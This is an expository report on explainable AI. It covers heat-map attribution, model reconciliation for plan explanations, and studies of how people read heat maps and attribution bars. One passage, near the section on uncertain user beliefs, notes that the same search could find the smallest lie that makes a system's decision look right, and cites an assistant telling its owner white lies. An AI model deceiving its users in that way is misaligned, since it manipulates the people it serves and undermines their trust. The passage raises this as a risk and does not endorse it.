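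Iterated integrated attributions, a method that averages gradients over several layers of the network, came first on all four scores for every network and collection. Some of the same researchers had developed it. On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM and the related Score-CAM came next, followed by SHAP and then integrated gradients. But integrated gradients did better than SHAP on the ordinary deletion test, so doing well on that test doesn't guarantee doing well on a contrastive one.

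Elisha and colleagues also conclude from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes. This is doubtful, since each score has a different formula. Some of the published group scores are also higher than the formulas allow if they are percentages, so it is safer to compare only methods tested on the same question. The new scores also rely on blacked-out pictures, although the trends were similar with blurring and other fillers.

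The study describes its framework as aligned with human thinking, but it did not test the maps on people. Its software also chose the foil automatically, using the second-highest-scoring class in the same group. A user who expected the network to answer "wolf" would need a different map, but the software could not infer that expectation from the network or the photograph.

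## Why do critics say that an explanation must start from the user's mental model?

Heat-map methods don't account for what the user expected. Some critics consider this a fault in the whole approach that a better choice of foil would only partly fix. The most detailed version of this objection comes from an Arizona State University research group that works on automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

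### Explanation as soliloquy

In much of the research on explaining plans, which goes back decades, a program shows that its plan is correct and sensible according to its own description of the situation, the available actions and the goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this a soliloquy. They argue that it fails when the user's understanding of the task differs significantly from the program's, which they expect in most realistic settings. For example, if a robot proves that its route is the shortest on its own map, the proof won't convince someone whose older map shows a shorter route.

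Critics argue that people ask for an explanation when what a system did conflicts with what they believed about it. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes the best possible move in a chess game. The move surprises us because it conflicts with what we believe about the toddler, but the same move by a grandmaster would need no explanation. On this view, an explanation should resolve the conflict, which requires some idea of the user's beliefs. Doctors routinely adapt their explanations to the listener when they describe a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to a patient.

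The 2017 paper was about plans and hardly mentioned classifiers, but its co-author Kambhampati extended the criticism to heat maps in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019). Kambhampati uses the term "pointing explanation" for marking the regions of an image that led a network to answer "Alaskan husky" or to diagnose a rare lung disease, and describes such explanations as primitive.

### Pointing and symbols

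Sreedharan and colleagues define a pointing explanation as one that mainly points to specific features of something both sides can see, such as the ears of a dog. A symbolic explanation, such as "its ears are upright," uses a vocabulary that both sides share. Pointing works even between people with no common language, but the listener has to guess what about the ears matters. Someone reading a heat map has to make the same kind of guess. The two stop-sign classifiers, for example, had identical maps although one detected red and the other octagons.

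Pointing also takes a lot of work when a decision unfolds over time. Suppose you took an earlier flight than a friend expected. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that to explain this by pointing, you would have to pick out the relevant parts of a video of everything the two of you had seen. Kambhampati calls these parts "space-time tubes", meaning regions of a recording tracked over time. With words, you could just say that the later flight would have made you miss a meeting.

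*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that communicating only in this way would put an intolerable cognitive load on people, and suggests that this load may have led humans to develop symbolic language. People invent words even for skills they learn mostly by watching and doing. Basketball players, for instance, say "pick and roll" for a whole pattern of movement. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the load.

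A heat map of a single photograph is easy to take in because the reader has only one picture to look at. A language model's answer is harder because each token has its own heat map. With a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the attributions for the prompt alone come to 150,000 numbers. No reader could study them all, so this part of the objection seems much stronger for a chatbot's long answer than for an image classifier's label.

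### How people explain things to each other

The critics also appeal to social science. Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to each other, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) takes three properties of good explanations from that review. A contrastive explanation shows why one thing happened and not an alternative. A selective explanation picks a few causes out of many, and a social one takes account of what the listener expects.

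Suppose a friend asks why you think the dog in a photograph is a husky. You would probably guess that your friend had a wolf in mind, mention one or two features that distinguish huskies from wolves, and leave out that the animal has four legs.

Heat maps have some of these properties. A map of the difference between two class scores is contrastive, provided that someone supplies the right foil. Heat maps are also selective, since they highlight only a few regions, but they select by the size of the attribution, which can be a poor guide to what the reader needs. A radiologist already expects a tumour classifier to respond to the tumour, so a bright patch there adds little. A faint patch on the hospital's label in the corner might be the most useful thing in the picture, and the radiologist could easily overlook it. Heat maps are not social, because the method has no information about the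 person viewing the map.

Software doesn't necessarily have to explain things as people do, since people also accept explanations that are fluent and wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues themselves warn that users may be satisfied with misleading explanations that match what they want to hear, and they advise against training a system to produce whatever explanations please users. Miller's properties are better understood as a hypothesis about what will help users, which experiments can test.

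### What goes into a heat map

The complaint about heat maps can be stated exactly. A heat-map method A computes

φ = A(f, x, c),

where f is the network, x is the input, c is the class whose score the user wants explained, and φ is the list of attributions. The baseline and other settings are part of A. Nothing in the formula stands for the user. If Ann and Ben, the two birdwatchers with different beliefs about an app, ask about the same photograph and the same class, they get the same map. The critics want a function with a fourth argument, E(f, x, c, h), where h is the user's mental model.

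An explanation can work without h, just as a dictionary gives every reader the same entry and lets them look for the part they need. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected a horse classifier's heat map to highlight the horse. When it highlighted the corner of a photograph instead, they could see the conflict without the software having any information about their expectation. But this worked because their expectation was about a location, which a picture can contradict. The map of one photograph can't settle Ann and Ben's disagreement about whether the app ever uses a wren's eyebrow.

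Another way to do without h would be to tell every user everything. Kambhampati rejects this because the system's entire model would be hard to communicate and, more importantly, too much for a person to understand. For a neural network, it would mean listing millions or billions of internal numbers. Any usable explanation has to leave almost everything out, so the dispute is about how to choose what to include. The critics would choose information the user is missing, rather than choosing by effect on the output as heat-map methods do.

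### Model reconciliation

The critics instead propose model reconciliation, which means changing the user's mental model just enough for the system's decision to make sense in it. Chakraborti and colleagues defined it for planning in 2017. This report uses the slightly stricter definition from *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021).

A planning model M contains a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it, effects and a cost. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, which is infinite if the plan would not reach the goal. Let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. There are two models:

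- M_R is the model that the robot or other agent uses to plan.
- M_H is the user's model of the agent. In practice it is the agent's estimate of what the user believes, since nobody has a planning file in their head.

The agent picks a plan that is the best in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R). The plan needs explaining if the user can think of a better one, that is, if C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H). An explanation is a set E of changes to the user's model after which the plan is the best there too:

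C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E).

Every change in E must make the user's model agree with the agent's, so the agent can't persuade the user with a falsehood. An E that satisfies these conditions is a complete explanation, and the smallest such E is called the minimally complete explanation.

Kambhampati illustrates the idea with a robot that searches a damaged building for injured people while a commander directs it from outside. Both start with the same map, but the robot discovers changes as it explores. We can add some numbers to see how the definition works. Suppose the commander's map shows three routes to an injured person, an east corridor that takes 4 minutes, a middle corridor that takes 6 and a west corridor that takes 9. The robot takes the middle corridor, and the commander wonders why. The robot's map differs from the commander's in four places:

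1. Rubble blocks the east corridor.
2. A wall has collapsed, which opens a way into a store room.
3. Rubble blocks the door at the far end of the store room.
4. A staircase in another wing has fallen down.

On the commander's map, the robot's plan costs 6 and the best plan costs 4. Once the map is corrected to show that rubble blocks the east corridor, the middle corridor is the best route. That one correction is therefore the minimally complete explanation, and the robot doesn't need to mention the other three differences.

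Now suppose a second commander knows about the rubble in the east corridor but wrongly thinks that the middle corridor is also blocked, and so expects the robot to take the west corridor. The smallest explanation is now "the middle corridor is open", because the commander's beliefs have changed and nothing else has. Sreedharan and colleagues give a similar example, in which rubble blocks the route the commander expected, but the robot only has to report that a path has opened.

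### Explanations that survive new information

A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose the first commander hears about the collapsed wall. A route through the store room would take only 3 minutes if rubble weren't blocking the door at the far end. The commander doesn't know about the rubble, so the robot's plan looks wrong again, even though the new information was true.

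The robot can prevent this by mentioning both the east corridor and the store-room door at the start. After that, no correction from the robot's map will make another route look better. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property monotonic. The table compares it with the other kinds they define, using the first commander's map.

| Kind of explanation | Differences mentioned | Is the plan now the best on the commander's map? | Does it stay the best after further corrections? |
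|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch (only differences that concern the plan's own steps) | None | No | No |
| Minimally complete | 1 | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Model patch (all differences) | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes |

The plan patch fails here because the two maps show the same middle corridor, and the commander's mistake concerns a route that the robot did not take. A heat map that explains only the predicted class can fail for the same reason, since the user's mistake may concern another class.

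Users can also be wrong about how the robot works. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch, which may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before moving. Its "tuck" action also makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, they will think the robot has failed to crouch. The monotonic explanation, which remains valid as the user learns more, consists of two other facts, that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. So a system can't always find the shortest monotonic explanation by adding to the shortest explanation.

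Neither kind is designed to make the user's whole mental model accurate. After the minimally complete explanation, the first commander still believes that the staircase in the other wing is standing, and might send a rescue team up it. An explanation can therefore take account of a user's mental model without improving it as much as possible. If users need to predict what a system will do in new cases, as in forward simulation, a longer explanation may be better than the minimal one.

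### How a program finds the explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program searches through possible versions of the user's model. It starts from the user's current model, M_H, and changes one statement at a time to match the robot's model, M_R. After each change, it runs a planner to check whether the robot's plan is now the best. It tries all single changes before any pairs and all pairs before any triples, so the first set that works is the smallest. To save time, it first tries changes that concern the robot's plan or the plan the user would currently prefer.

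The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from M_R, where the plan is certainly the best, and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can leave unmentioned while the plan remains the best no matter which of them the user later learns about. The explanation includes all the other differences.

If the user's model differs from the robot's in n ways, there are 2ⁿ possible versions of the model, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues measured how long this takes on standard planning problems, using a "user's" model made by deleting random parts of the robot's model. On four problems about stacking blocks, the search for a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

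How much less the user had to read varied a lot. In another set of block-stacking problems with ten differences, the minimally complete explanations included two or three of them and the monotonic ones between three and five. For problems about a planetary rover, one or two were enough. In a delivery domain with five differences, both kinds of explanation needed four or five, so the search for a shorter explanation helped the user very little. How much a system gains by knowing the user's beliefs depends on how many of the user's mistakes affect the decision.

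### A test with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the theory on people in a 2019 study, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, using a simulated search-and-rescue task.

In the first experiment, 22 participants took the robot's role. They saw the true map, the robot's plan and a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was the best. Each participant explained 12 plans. The 12 participants who received no further instructions mostly passed on every difference between the maps. The other 10 were told to use as little information as possible and mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

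The researchers had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being asked, as Miller's selective property would suggest, but participants did not. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that this was because the maps had few enough differences to list them all and participants were under no time pressure. Participants were also more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added written comments, for example to compare the costs of two routes or to argue against a route the teammate might have expected. Since the instructions told everyone to mark corrections on a map, the experiment can't show that people would have chosen this form of explanation themselves.

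In the second experiment, 27 participants took the commander's role. They saw a map that might differ from the robot's and judged whether each of 12 plans was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. For 5 points they could ask for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, participants who asked were overwhelmingly able to judge the plan correctly. When the corrections were not enough to prove that a plan was the best, participants usually recognised this.

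These results show that people can understand and use such explanations. But every explanation in the experiment came from a comparison of the two maps. No group received one computed from the robot's map alone, so the experiment can't show that reconciliation works better. The participants were also few and young, and the "mental model" was a map on the screen, while real users' beliefs are harder to find out.

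The theory was less successful at predicting when people want an explanation. It predicted that participants would ask whenever their own map showed a better plan than the robot's, but about 40 per cent of the time they did not. About a third of the time, they asked even though the robot's plan was the best on their map. The scoring explains some of this, because asking lost them 5 points but could save them from losing 20. In an earlier report on the experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues note that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more likely to ask than the other.

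Another likely reason is that people are not perfect planners. The definition assumes the user can work out the best plan from their own model. Someone who can't may miss a real conflict or see one that isn't there. In their survey of the field, Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the user needs help with the reasoning even if their beliefs are correct.

### When the user's beliefs are uncertain

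In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot had access to the user's model in the same format as its own, though they recognised that a real robot would have to learn it. The assumption is most reasonable in tasks like search and rescue, where everyone starts with the same blueprint and the robot can keep track of what it has discovered since. It is harder to justify for a radiologist using a neural network, because there is no blueprint for what the radiologist believes about the network.

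Sreedharan and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the robot consider several models that the user might have. The robot can then look for one explanation that works for all of them, or ask the user questions to rule some out. They tested both approaches on 30 planning problems in which the robot was unsure about three of the user's beliefs. Explanations that had to work for all the models contained one to six changes. When the robot could ask questions, it needed at most three. Finding an explanation took from a few seconds to about half an hour.

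The same method can produce one explanation for several people with different beliefs. In one example, a commander and a rescuer inside the building expect the robot to take different routes, and three corrections to the map are enough to explain its plan to both, although one correction is useful only to the rescuer. This weakens the claim that every user needs an individual explanation, since one explanation can serve a group if it covers its members' likely mistakes. A published heat map could in principle do the same, but someone would first have to find out what those mistakes are, and a heat map would have to be able to correct them.

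Knowing the user's beliefs also makes it easier to deceive them. If a program is allowed to make false changes to the user's mental model, the same search will find the smallest lie that makes its decision look right. Kambhampati gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get them to eat healthily. A heat map can be misleading, but a method with no information about the reader can't adjust the map to that reader's prejudices. An auditor who doesn't trust the company that runs a system may therefore have good reason to prefer an explanation that is the same for everyone.

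### What is left of the objection for classifiers?

Chakraborti and colleagues, who are among the critics, accept that an explanation that ignores the user's mental model (a "soliloquy") may be good enough for expert debuggers who know the system's internals intimately. This may concede too much, since developers can have false beliefs about their own networks. A developer who assumes that a bright watermark always indicates a shortcut would misread many of the maps in Clark and colleagues' experiments, however well they understood the code.

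The other exception is when there is no shared vocabulary, and pointing may be the only possible explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues describe marked regions as the default for image classifiers, because the image is what the network and the user have in common. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend's face but would struggle to say how. Chakraborti and colleagues remark that people usually ask each other to explain reasoning, not perception. If so, it is not obvious that a standard based on human explanations should apply to a network that recognises dogs.

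That defence is weaker for text and tables, where the features are words or named columns that the user already understands. A loan applicant knows what "collateral" means, so the lender can't blame a missing vocabulary for an unhelpful explanation. Yet the attribution for collateral is the same whether the applicant thinks the lender ignores savings or considers only savings. Diagnosis from scans falls in between, because doctors have many words for what they see and often give reasons for their conclusions.

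Even where the objection applies, the remedy, model reconciliation, doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. It requires the system's model and the user's model to consist of the same kind of separate statements, such as "rubble blocks the east corridor", and a way to check which decision would be best after any of them changed. A neural network has internal numbers instead, and users have no beliefs about individual numbers that an explanation could correct.

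Recent work has extended reconciliation mostly within planning. For example, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies it to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous quantities such as a water level. The method explains to a user why a task has no solution, and it again compares an explicit model of the agent with an explicit model of the human. To apply the idea to a neural network, researchers would first have to describe the network in terms the user understands.

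Critics are right that heat maps for image and text classifiers take no account of the user, but how much this matters depends on what the user has got wrong. A faithful map can correct a mistake about which region matters without any information about the user. If the mistake is about which property of a region matters, or what the network does with other photographs, knowing the user's beliefs would not be enough to fix the map, because the user needs information that coloured regions can't express.

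Kambhampati and colleagues want AI systems to explain decisions in the user's own vocabulary as well as by highlighting relevant regions. They see a use for heat maps when that vocabulary is incomplete. If a program lacks the words to describe part of a decision, it could highlight the relevant region and ask the user to name what is there.

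## How do people draw conclusions from a heat map?

The critics' argument rests partly on the factual claim that what people conclude from an explanation depends on what they already believed. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) turns a version of this claim into a formula for heat maps and compares its predictions with people's answers.

### Comparing the map with one's own

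In one example, people had to guess whether a network had labelled a photograph "toaster" or "quill". They leaned towards "toaster" without a heat map, but after seeing one they were fairly sure, correctly, that the label was "quill".

Yang and colleagues explain such changes of mind in two steps. People who know nothing specific about a system first expect it to judge as they would, so someone who sees a toaster expects the label "toaster". They then imagine which parts of the picture they would mark to justify each label, and compare the heat map with those marks. If it looks more like their marks for "quill", they shift towards expecting that label.

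The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ over c′ of p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x).

Here x is the photograph, e the heat map and c a possible label. The prior, P(c | x), is the probability the reader gives to label c before seeing the map, and P(c | e, x) is the probability afterwards. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is how likely the reader would be to produce this map to justify label c.

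To calculate the likelihood, we need a measure of how similar two maps are. Let d be the map that the reader would have drawn for a label, with a brightness dᵢ at each pixel i. Yang and colleagues use

sim(e, d) = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² · √Σdᵢ²),

which is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap at all. If a picture has four squares, the heat map marks the first two and the reader would have marked the second and third, the similarity is 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5.

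The likelihood then falls exponentially as the maps become less similar:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ(1 − sim(e, d))),

where λ is the decay rate. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people extend what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two become less alike, and that this decline is roughly exponential.

Suppose a reader gives the true label a probability of 0.7 and the foil 0.3. The heat map has a similarity of 0.3 to what the reader would have drawn for the true label and 0.8 to what they would have drawn for the foil. With an illustrative decay rate of 4, the likelihoods are

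- true label: 4 · exp(−4 · 0.7) ≈ 0.24
- foil: 4 · exp(−4 · 0.2) ≈ 1.80

The new probability of the foil is therefore (0.3 · 1.80) / (0.3 · 1.80 + 0.7 · 0.24) ≈ 0.76, so the reader concludes from the map that the network probably made a mistake.

A reader who started out 95 per cent sure of the true label would have reached only 0.28 for the foil, and would still expect the network to be right. So the same map can lead two people to opposite predictions, even if they would have drawn the same things. Prior beliefs also affect the formula's result through the drawings. Ben, the birdwatcher who thinks his app relies on shape and background, would presumably mark different parts of a wren from Ann, who thinks it uses the eyebrow.

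The formula also implies that some maps will not change a reader's expectation. Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a map that highlights the whole dog has no effect on a reader who would mark the whole dog for both "husky" and "shih-tzu".

### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues tested this with 89 photographs, 30 that a standard image classifier had labelled correctly and 59 that it had labelled incorrectly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the network had given. One was the true label. The other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network had been right, a class it often confused with the true one. A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and 46 others also saw heat maps. The researchers made the maps with Bayesian teaching, a method that here works much like RISE, using 1,000 random masks per photograph.

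Two further groups made the drawings. A group of 65 people outlined the object named by the true label, and a group of 72 marked the regions they thought would have led "the robot" to the foil. Yang and colleagues averaged the drawings for each label. They took the prior for each photograph from the control group's answers, so the decay rate was the only number they had to fit to the answers of people who saw the maps.

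The control group chose the true label 73 per cent of the time, so they predicted the network's answer well when it was right and badly when it was wrong, as the table shows.

| | Correct predictions without a map | Correct predictions with a map |
|---|---|---|
| Network was wrong | 33% | 47% |
| Network was right | 86% | 83% |

The maps helped people predict the network's mistakes, but even with a map they predicted fewer than half, which is worse than tossing a coin. When the network was right, the maps made people's predictions slightly less accurate, perhaps because a network can reach the right label by relying on something odd, which a reader may take as a sign of error. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the network's answer less accurately with the map than without it.

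The theory reproduced this pattern. It predicted a gain of 12 percentage points on the network's mistakes, where the real gain was 14, and a smaller effect when the network was right. It did so even though its formula contains no information about which photographs the network got wrong. Across the photographs, the theory's predictions correlated with people's actual success at .86.

A formula that ignored the heat maps might also have had a high correlation, because the prior already consists of real people's answers about the same photographs. It is more informative that the likelihood improved the predictions. Yang and colleagues fitted the decay rate to 88 photographs at a time and predicted the answers for the one left out. The full formula had a smaller error than the prior alone. It also did better than a version that compared the maps by adding up the differences between pixels and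 one in which the likelihood did not fall steadily with dissimilarity. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, but not the correlation.

### Limits of the theory

The first step of the theory has weaker support than the second, because the 73 per cent result fits several explanations. People may have chosen the true label because they expected the network to judge as they do, because they had heard that image classifiers are usually accurate, or because they were naming what was in the picture.

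The drawings are a further weakness. One group was asked to outline an object, while the other was asked to guess what a robot had looked at. The researchers also dropped 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels, because their drawings were too far from the average. This was a reasonable way to remove people who weren't paying attention, and a stricter cut-off gave similar results. But it may also have removed people who sincerely disagreed about what mattered, who are the people the critics are concerned about.

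The formula also predicts only which label people expect. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, the map highlights the corner of the photograph. Hardly anyone would mark that corner to justify "horse" or "cow", so the map has about the same low similarity to both drawings, and the formula predicts that the reader's expectation will barely change. That may be correct about the label, but Lapuschkin and colleagues learned a great deal from such a map about what the classifier relied on. The formula treats each photograph separately, although a person who has just seen ten maps of horses with bright corners will probably read the eleventh differently.

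### Adding up bars

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) developed a more recent theory, centered on memory, for explanations of tabular data. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output. In one task, the students used five measurements, such as alcohol and acidity, to predict whether the model would call a wine Type 1 or Type 2. After each prediction, they saw the model's answer. Some saw signed attributions, drawn as red bars for one type and blue bars for the other. Others saw unsigned bars, which showed only how strongly each measurement supported the model's answer, with opposing evidence set to zero. A third version of the task had no explanation.

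Without an explanation, students picked a few measurements that seemed to matter, ignored the rest and compared the wine with wines they remembered. With signed bars, they all came to weigh the red bars against the blue. Many looked only at the longest bars unless the case was close.

Students used the unsigned bars in more varied ways. Some recalled earlier wines that had similar values for the measurements with the longest bars. Others worked out from experience which type each measurement favoured, then added up the bars as if they had signs. A few looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as predicting Type 1 whenever acetic acid had a longer bar than alcohol. This last strategy is flawed because a bar's length depends on the measurement's value. Alcohol might have a long bar in one wine because the level is high and in another because it is low, and the two bars could point to different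 types. Some students became confused and stopped using the bars.

Rawshan and colleagues then wrote a program for each strategy. The programs share a model of memory, in which a remembered case x′ counts towards the prediction for a new case x with the weight

S(x, x′) = exp(−α · d(x, x′)) / √t,

where d is the distance between the two cases, α is how sharply the person distinguishes them, and t is the time since they saw x′. The probability of a label is the share of the total weight that belongs to remembered cases with that label. If two remembered wines are equally similar to the new one, but the Type 1 wine is four times as far back in memory as the Type 2 wine, it has half the weight, and the predicted probability of Type 2 is 2/3. Cases from too long ago drop out entirely. The exponential is the same idea that Yang and colleagues took from Shepard, but here it compares a new case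 with old ones instead of a map with an imagined map.

The program for adding up signed bars hardly needs this memory, because the bars approximately add up to the model's score. A person can therefore predict the output by arithmetic without learning anything about wine or the model. The results of a larger study with 335 people, recruited online, fit this explanation. On a task about types of forest, people were right 95 per cent of the time when they could see signed bars. When the bars were removed, the same people were right 57 per cent of the time, about the same as people who had never seen an explanation.

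Rawshan and colleagues inferred each person's strategy without having them think aloud, by finding the program that best matched their answers. Among people with unsigned bars, 37 to 39 per cent seemed to add them up, depending on the dataset. Between 22 and 35 per cent seemed to ignore them, and only 3 to 7 per cent seemed to look for patterns in the bars alone. Random guessing was the best match for the answers of about 14 per cent of all participants.

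Adding up unsigned bars was the most successful strategy, and ignoring them was generally among the worst. On the wine data, adding up was clearly better than every other strategy. On the forest and income datasets, the only strategy it clearly beat was ignoring the bars, so the evidence against the remaining strategies is mixed. Only the wine model was a neural network; the other two models were collections of decision trees.

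The programs match people's answers fairly well. With signed bars, they gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 0.73, against 0.65 for the best of three ordinary machine-learning models that Rawshan and colleagues fitted for comparison. The gap was wider for unsigned bars, at 0.68 against 0.55. However, the programs have more adjustable settings than the comparison models, and the researchers tuned and scored the programs on the same 18 answers per session. On a measure that penalises extra settings, the programs still scored slightly better for unsigned bars and for no explanation, but two of the comparison models scored better for signed bars. Eighteen answers are also few for telling strategies apart. The strategies the students described are therefore better established than the percentages.

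CoAX tried to exclude prior beliefs, so it is only a weak test of whether they matter. It used topics on which participants would have few opinions and replaced labels such as "low quality" with neutral ones. People still read the same bars differently, so some of the variation must come from something other than beliefs about the topic.

### Filling in what the bars leave out

People probably draw conclusions partly from what they believe about the explanation itself. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each participant saw an applicant's SHAP values as a bar chart and answered questions about it.

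All nine participants could say which features had affected the score most and whether each had raised or lowered it. But when the interviewer asked what would happen if a feature increased, four based their answers on the bars. One reasoned that because three features had lowered the score, their values must be too low and the applicant should raise them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of inference from SHAP values is unreliable.

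These participants understood everything the chart displayed. They went wrong when they filled in a missing piece of information with a plausible guess about how such charts work, apparently without noticing they were guessing.

More information didn't reliably help. Xuan and colleagues next showed participants the SHAP chart beside two other kinds of explanation, which together contained the answers to all the questions. One participant had earlier thought that a different chart ranked the features by importance, which it does not. When the SHAP chart showed a similar ranking, the participant took this as confirmation. Another participant couldn't understand the SHAP bars and kept using a preferred chart for questions it didn't have the information to answer. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common such errors are, but they show that people can keep a false belief about an explanation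 even after seeing a better one.

### How the display changes the reading

People may misread a heat map even when it contains the answer. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short English reviews. The shade of red behind each word supposedly marked how much it had counted towards a model's decision. Participants rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any connection between a word's colour and its meaning or length was due to chance.

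The shade of red had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did read the colours. But other things affected the ratings too:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the effect reversed. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- A word's rank mattered as well as its shade, so the same red counted for less when other words were redder.
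- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour.

The last effect is the most relevant to mental models. Participants had been told that the model was judging whether reviews were positive, and they seem to have mixed their own views of what was important with what the colours indicated. One rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would matter, even though heat maps are meant to reveal that kind of reliance.

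Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again in English with real integrated-gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but word position affected them only in the German one. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used English sentences from Wikipedia in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* and again found an effect of word length but not of position. There is therefore little reason to think that readers of English generally overrate words at the start or end of a sentence.

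The Wikipedia study found that the colours of neighbouring words affect how important a word seems. With random colours, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read the two as a unit. A word seemed less important beside a darker word that was unrelated to it. When Jacovi and colleagues used real SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left. The direction of a neighbour's influence is therefore hard to predict.

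Some of these distortions are easy to remove. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured backgrounds with a small bar for each word, all the same width, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other effects remained. They also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the biases they had measured. This removed the drift over the course of the experiment but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

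The look of a map matters for photographs too. In the study of drawing styles by Zhao and colleagues, each of the 90 participants saw nine versions of every Grad-CAM map, with different cut-offs for what to display, and picked those that fitted the object. The researchers chose maps that fitted imperfectly. People accepted an average of 3.6 versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object, but 2.4 when it covered just part of the object, even though the researchers had asked for maps that covered the object and little else.

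People preferred maps that were too large, more strongly for heat maps and contour lines than for plain masks, which show every marked pixel alike. On a heat map, people can discount the dim areas. For one picture of a polar bear, one participant accepted six versions of the heat map, while another accepted only three of the mask made from the same data. People were also less willing to accept maps whose bright areas were scattered.

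The similarity measure that Yang and colleagues use doesn't account for this. Suppose a reader would mark a whole dog. A map that covers exactly half the dog has a similarity of 0.71 to that drawing, and so does a map that covers the dog and an equal area of grass. The formula treats the two maps as equally good evidence for "dog", but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that people would find the second more convincing. This inference is only tentative, because their participants judged fit and didn't predict a network's output. If it is right, a method that produces large, smooth blobs may persuade people more than it should.

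### How much depends on the reader's beliefs?

These studies support the critics' claim that readers do not all take the same meaning from a heat map. The review experiment is especially clear evidence, because people's own opinions of the words affected their ratings even though the colours were random. Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that, for photographs, one can predict people's conclusions fairly well from what they expected and what they would have marked.

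Yang and colleagues averaged the expectations of one group and the drawings of two others, and used these averages to predict the answers of a fourth group. They did not use anyone's own expectations to predict that person's answers, so their study does not show that an explanation must take account of each user's beliefs. The success of the averages suggests that people share many of their expectations about everyday photographs. A designer could allow for these shared expectations without knowing anything about the individual user. For example, replacing coloured backgrounds with bars removed the effect of word length without any information about the reader.

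A direct test would first ask each participant which label they expect and what they would mark. It would then check whether these answers predict that person's reading of the map better than the group average does. The improvement would probably be small for toasters and quills, and larger for scans that a radiologist and a patient would mark in very different places.

The table studies also suggest that the critics define a mental model too narrowly. Even if an explainer knew exactly what someone believed about a lender's network, the explainer would not know whether that person takes a negative bar as advice to increase the feature. To predict what the person will conclude, the explainer would also need to know what they believe about the bars.

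## Do heat maps help people predict what a network will do?

Researchers can use forward simulation to check the conclusions people draw from heat maps. Heat maps have usually improved people's predictions of a network's output by a few percentage points or not at all, but the gains were much larger on a few tasks. Those tasks give some idea of when a heat map is useful.

### Why prediction?

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them understand a network. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a network's output. The paper found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of anywhere from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points.

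Baer and colleagues treat prediction as a minimum requirement. If an explanation can't help people predict what a system will do in a simple, controlled task, it probably won't help them make better decisions in practice.

A high score is evidence of understanding only if people couldn't have got it some other way. Hase and Bansal designed their test, which they ran in 2020, to rule out several alternatives:

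- People make predictions about different inputs from the ones they saw explained. Otherwise the explanation may give the answer away, as LIME does if it comes with the predicted probability.
- The experimenters also measure how well people predict after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- The network is right in half of the test cases and wrong in the other half, so people gain nothing by simply giving the true answer.
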